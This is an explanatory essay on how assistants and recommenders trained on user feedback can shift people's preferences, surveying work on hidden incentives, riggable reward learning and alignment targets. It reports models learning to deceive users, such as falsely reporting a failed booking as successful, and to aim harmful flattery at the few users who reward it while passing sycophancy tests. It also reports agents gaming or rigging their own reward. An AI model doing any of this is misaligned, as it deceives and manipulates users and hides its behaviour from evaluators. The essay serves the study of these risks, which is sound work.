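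*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, models viewers' choices with separate terms for their intrinsic preferences and the recommendations they see. The second term accounts for a recommendation's effect on the current choice, so it belongs in the response equation. A recommendation's effect on later preferences would need a separate term in the state equation.

### Learning influence from influenced data

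The main objection to joint models is that analysts usually fit them to the same endogenous logs that made them necessary. If analysts cannot distinguish a person's taste from the assistant's influence in a log, adding a term for influence does not supply the missing information. The term's fitted value may then depend mostly on the assumed form of the equations. Carroll and colleagues rely on logs from many different recommenders, which they think are likely to be available in practice. But if each recommender served a different kind of user, or replaced the last one as fashions changed, differences between the logs could have causes other than the recommenders' influence.

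Randomised data address the objection most directly, but measuring a gradual change takes a lot of data. Suppose the music service tosses a coin each week to choose between 20% and 80% jazz. In the original example, the choice changes the following week's acceptance rate by 1.5 percentage points. With 25 responses to jazz a week, measuring this effect with a standard error of half a point takes about 1,600 person-weeks. A service with thousands of users can collect that easily, but a single user would need about 30 years. The service can therefore learn how exposure affects people on average, but has to assume that a particular listener responds similarly.

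Keeping people on the same randomly chosen share for a year would raise the difference to about 15 points, so a study would need far fewer people to detect it, but it would also change their tastes much more. A single random intervention would change tastes less, but its results are harder to interpret because the recommender may adjust to its effects. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the sleep reminders were random but the feeds that followed were not, so the lasting change combines people's own persistence with the recommender's response.

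Simulation can show whether a method would recover the right dynamics if its assumptions were true. It also lets researchers check estimates of preferences, which they can never observe in real people. It does not show that real people follow the simulated equations. A stronger test is to predict how a small group will respond to a new policy and then try the policy on them. The two models of the jazz listener fit the old log equally well, but ten weeks after a cut to 20% jazz, one predicts an acceptance rate of 60% and the other about 50%.

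When such a test is too risky, an operator can use every model that fits the log instead of choosing one. In the jazz example, suppose the operator considers values of $b$ from 0 to 0.05. These models predict long-run acceptance rates from 30% to 60% at 20% jazz, but from 55% to 60% at 70% jazz, which is close to the logged policy. An assistant that acts only when the models roughly agree would therefore stay near its old behaviour. This limits the harm from a wrong model, but it also preserves the effects of early accidents on that behaviour, and the new log would do little to narrow the range of models.

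## Learning targets the assistant cannot steer

An assistant can use a model of its influence either to avoid changing people or to change them, depending largely on the score that training maximises. A score based on approval can reward an assistant for making people easier to please, or for prompting approval that is weak evidence of a good answer. This can happen without a plan to manipulate anyone, because training keeps whatever behaviour raised the score, even if it did so by changing the person or the record.

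### Incentives that training can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes. Such changes can be useful, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and fewer of the predicted crashes happen. They are a problem when a system improves its score through a change its designers did not want. For example, a news recommender may become more accurate because its readers have become more predictable.

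They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's performance, and *hidden* if the system learns as though the incentive were absent. A recommender that optimises only the next click may have a hidden incentive to change what people will click next month. A different training method can reveal the incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

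One test is a repeated game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Whatever the previous move, defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperating stands for any action that gives up current reward to change later conditions, such as shifting a user's tastes. The learners maximised only the current reward, so they should have defected, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

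Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have higher rewards when the method compared them, so it was more likely to copy them.

A simpler algorithm, Q-learning, failed because its data were not independent. It was set to value only the current reward, and it estimated the reward of each move from experience. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly recorded defection after defection and cooperation after cooperation. This made the two moves look about equally good, although defecting earns a higher reward whichever move came before. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An objective that covers only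 one step therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its longer-term influence.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's investment goes to another. It greatly reduced cooperation in the tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training made users' interests change faster and further, though only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see, so its results are evidence about training methods but don't show how real readers respond.

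### Training on users' reactions

A language model can influence its score in more ways than a system that only picks articles. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained models on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. The models learned harmful behaviour wherever the users rewarded it. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

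In another setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from context and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's. Good personalisation can therefore make the problem harder to find, because the model can confine its bad behaviour to the few users who reward it. Training on ratings from paid raters carries less of this risk, since a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it.

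Mixing in general safety examples helped little, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model often worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and started discouraging people from booking. Because the users were simulated and Williams and colleagues picked settings where they expected trouble, the experiments show what behavior this kind of training can produce, but not how often it would occur in practice.

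In later work with real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a separate model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a third reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the new reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight.

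The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and too much optimisation for hearts produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People often use the heart to close a conversation, so a warm goodbye can collect hearts without making the conversation more useful. Such goodbyes change the interaction data, but there is no evidence that they changed the users. Before the test, the predicted rate of hearts had correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate across ten versions of the chatbot. But Han and colleagues had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show how well hearts would reflect a conversation's usefulness once a model was trained to earn them.

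### Three beliefs about two parents

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when an agent can gain by steering what it learns. A *reward function* $R$ gives a score to every complete history $h$ of actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ turns each history into probabilities for the possible reward functions. If the agent's beliefs about its environment are $\xi$, the expected score of a policy $\pi$ is

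$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h).$$

The second sum scores the history $h$ and also uses $h$ as evidence for which reward function $R$ to score it with. An agent can therefore get a high score by doing well, or by reaching a history that makes an easy-to-satisfy reward function probable.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while medicine is worth 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the child expects each parent to say.

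Suppose first that the parents agree, and that "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely. The child expects 5.5 from asking either parent, and the answer reveals something that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*. Formally, there is a rule $\eta$ that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment is the real one:

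$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

Now suppose the parents' answers are independent, so that all four combinations are equally likely. The child still expects 5.5 from either parent. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking the right goal for certain, and asking the father makes medicine the right goal for certain. $\eta$ would have to assign both goals to this world with certainty, which no rule can do, so the process is influenceable. In half of the possible worlds, the child's choice of parent decides the career, although the child can't tell in advance which career each choice leads to.

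This process still has a weaker property. Let $e(h)$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history $h$. A process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history $h_m$ onwards, the expected value

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. It follows that $e$ is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The child starts with an even mixture of the two goals and moves entirely to one or the other, each with probability one half, so the average stays even. The target can move, but no action moves it in a direction that the agent could have predicted.

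The share of short answers in the Pólya urn is also a martingale, although it settles at different values by chance. An assistant that learned the person's taste from this share would still fail the test for unriggability, because the test covers every policy the assistant could follow. If the person accepts everything, always offering short answers would push the share towards 100%.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is now *riggable*, and the child can pick a career by picking which parent to ask. Suppose also that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1, whichever career results. Asking her is then worse under both reward functions, worth 9 instead of 10 to a banker and 0 instead of 1 to a doctor. The child asks her anyway, because 9 as a banker beats 1 as a doctor. The best policy under an unriggable process never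 accepts a certain loss under every reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes such a loss optimal.

A chatbot could be in the child's position. A user might say yes both to "Shall I keep it brief?" and to "Would you like the full explanation?" If brief answers earn approval more easily, a chatbot that knows this can ask the first question and then faithfully follow the user's instruction to be brief.

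### A chess player who prefers to lose

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the average target stays the same and the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

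Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can enlarge the set of possible environments and construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. They present this as showing how close the two properties are. It also shows that, even under the stronger property, a target the agent cannot change may still be the wrong one. The constructed process has the same best policy as the original, so swapping remains optimal in the chess example. For the independent parents, the construction assigns odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

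### Learning what would have happened

A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope during the next hour can write the goal itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the goal that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its goal.

To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy $\bar\pi$ and uses the reward function that the process would have learned under it:

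$$P(R\mid\eta_{\bar\pi},\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\bar\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho).$$

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where each step reduced the score by 0.1 and the agent had to walk to a parent to ask. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct because the default policy was to go to her. When both agents knew that both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. This kept its goal an even mixture of banker and doctor, so it took the banker's money for a nominal score of 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, it scored −0.1, while the counterfactual agent scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its nominal score was 5.2, but judged by the mother's answer it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

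In the second comparison, the ordinary agent is wrong to ask the father only because the default policy made the mother the authority. If the default had been to ask the father, asking him would have been correct. Under this construction, the designer, not the agent, chooses the authority.

The designer also has to define the learning process completely in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. For a user model, the target might be what a person would have wanted if the assistant had never acted. Ordinary logs don't contain that information, and if the assistant estimates it from data it has influenced, it can still steer the target by changing the estimate.

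### When people change for good reasons

A counterfactual target works best when there is a settled fact to learn. But people learn, mature and change their minds, sometimes with an assistant's help, and a target that leaves out these changes can be as unwelcome as one the assistant controls.

Carroll and colleagues use *dynamic reward Markov decision processes* to describe the problem. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a single reward function and a rule for how each action changes the state. In the dynamic version, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the user state $\theta$, which the assistant's actions can change, so the same event can score differently under each $\theta$. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under the reward function of every user state that could arise.

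In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy content, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would rate the first showing at −100, but once converted he would rate each further showing at 100. If each rating comes from his state at that moment, three showings total 100, so an assistant that maximises this total will convert him. The mathematics alone does not justify discounting the converted Bob's ratings, because the numbers could be identical for exercises that someone dreads at first and later values. In that case, the same influence would look like good help.

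### Short and long horizons

A common suggestion is to limit how far ahead the assistant plans. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can mean that changing someone loses more reward than it gains. Converting Bob, for example, gives a higher total reward only from the third showing. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple case with two possible reward functions, a deterministic world and an irreversible change in the person. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, maximising moment-by-moment reward over a long enough horizon always favours the change.

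But short horizons create their own incentives. Clickbait makes the next click more likely but erodes trust, so a system that optimises only one step ahead will favour it. A longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The right horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and changing the horizon to remove one kind can introduce another.

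### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement an assistant should serve when the person changes. Here "inaction" means a policy in which the assistant does nothing.

| Notion | What the assistant maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's value to the person as they are then | It pays to make the person easier to please |
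| Final reward | The whole history's value to the person at the end | Earlier objections to being changed do not count |
| Initial reward | The whole history's value to the person at the start | It can lock in early views, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Value to the person as they would have become under inaction | It gives up on improving that natural course, and can still cause unwanted change |
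| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's natural course unchanged | It may permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step's value to the present person | It can favour clickbait, and it makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | Value by one chosen standard | Someone has to choose the standard, and serving it can still move the person away from it |
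| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every reachable standard, with no such policy better overall | Often only inaction qualifies |

Recommenders trained over long horizons come closest to the first notion. The standard method of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

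The third notion does not remove the incentive to change people, although it seems as if it should. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike it, at −10 per step. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. In doing so it changes his preferences, although that is not its goal.

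ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the most cautious criterion. It permits influence only if the user would accept the result over inaction in every state that could arise, including states that nobody would want to bring about. If a bad enough tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics, the pupil in that state can veto a good tutor's lessons. *Constructive Alignment* similarly concludes that the criterion would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

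### Ignoring effects that pass through the person

A different approach removes the reward for influence without deciding which preferences are best. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The assistant's objective then leaves out any benefit that its action $a$ produces by changing the delicate state $Z$. Instead of the usual score $U(a,Z_a)$, it maximises

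$$U(a,Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value the delicate state would have had under a default action $\bar a$.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a melting ice cream, and someone is standing on the short path to it. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, and 1 if it takes the long path. If the objective scores a push as though the person were still standing on the path, pushing them gains nothing, and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path. For a music service, a similar objective would score the jazz it recommends next month by the taste the listener would have had under default recommendations, so the service would get no extra reward for building up a taste for jazz.

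Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of this method on the simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later, because it made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation more accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often.

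None of the methods stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing an assistant's reason to change a person does not give it a reason to avoid changing them. The approach is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to be bad. Interests that grow with exposure are not stable, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Experiments can identify the quantity the objective requires only for effects within a single step, so for longer-term effects designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions.

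The choice of default adds another difficulty. The assistant could hold the person's state fixed at its current value each time it makes a decision. If Bob happened to become a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would then score conspiracy content by his new standards and keep supplying it. Every accidental change becomes the starting point for the next decision, so the result can be path dependent even if the assistant has no incentive to steer. Holding the state fixed at its original value avoids this but brings back the problems of initial reward.

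### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the change itself, whether or not the assistant has an incentive to cause it. The limits compare the user state expected under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with the one expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_t\Delta_t\le B.$$

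Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at any one time, and $B$ is a budget for the total.

The jazz listener's acceptance rate rises from 40% towards 60% when the service plays 80% jazz. If the baseline plays 20% jazz, the gap between the acceptance rates under the service and the baseline is 1.5 percentage points after one week and approaches 15. A budget of 60 percentage points for the sum of the weekly gaps runs out in week 10. If the baseline plays 70% jazz, the same budget lasts until week 33, although the listener's experience is identical. An operator allowed to choose its own previous recommender as the baseline would therefore have very little influence to declare.

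The paper does not specify the baseline, the distance measure or the limits, and says that each choice reflects value judgments. It suggests that a human tutor could be the baseline for a teaching assistant. It also concedes that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing course reflects addiction or discrimination, since leaving them alone would then be harmful.

A more specific weakness of the formula is that it compares only averages. If clicks strengthen an interest and refusals weaken it by the same amount, someone who starts at zero is equally likely to drift to either extreme, so their expected interest stays at zero. Compared with a baseline that leaves the interest at zero, $\Delta_t$ is then zero, even though the person almost certainly ends far from where they started. A limit meant to prevent path dependence would need to compare the whole distributions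 of user states, which would detect this change.

The influence limit is one of five constraints in the paper. Under the other four, the assistant must avoid creating conflict between a person's wants and values, act in ways the person will endorse afterwards, avoid increasing their factual errors, and keep their options open when their preferences are uncertain. Later endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because an assistant can earn it by changing the person's standards, and the influence limit would have to prevent that.

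### Preferences about one's own preferences

Limits and defaults do not distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one of the same size. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that telling them apart requires knowing the person's preferences about their own preferences. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and a recommender designed to leave tastes alone would not help. People also care how a change comes about. They may accept one that results from their own exploration but object to the same change if someone else caused it without permission.

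One proposal is for a recommender to predict how an item would change a user and ask for consent first, as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they can reject a wrong one, such as a love of 1970s musicals. This gives users some control over the user model, but it relies on the recommender to predict its own influence correctly.

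Even a clearly stated higher preference may not settle what the assistant should do. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her second request could be a considered change of mind or the lapse that the first was meant to prevent.

The strongest objection is that an assistant could influence the higher preferences too. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might first change what a user wants to want, then change the user's tastes with the user's full consent. They argue that higher preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, though an experience such as chronic illness can alter them, and they leave open how easily a recommender could do so. Appealing to a still higher level of preference would raise the same question.

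If the assistant learns these preferences by asking for consent at a time and in words it chooses, it can anchor people's answers, just as showing a prediction can anchor a rating. Asking people before they first use the assistant avoids this, but may hold them to an answer from years ago after they have changed for good reasons. A partial remedy would be for someone else to repeat the questions at fixed times and in fixed words. The assistant could still influence people between the questions, but it could no longer choose the timing or wording most likely to produce a favorable answer.
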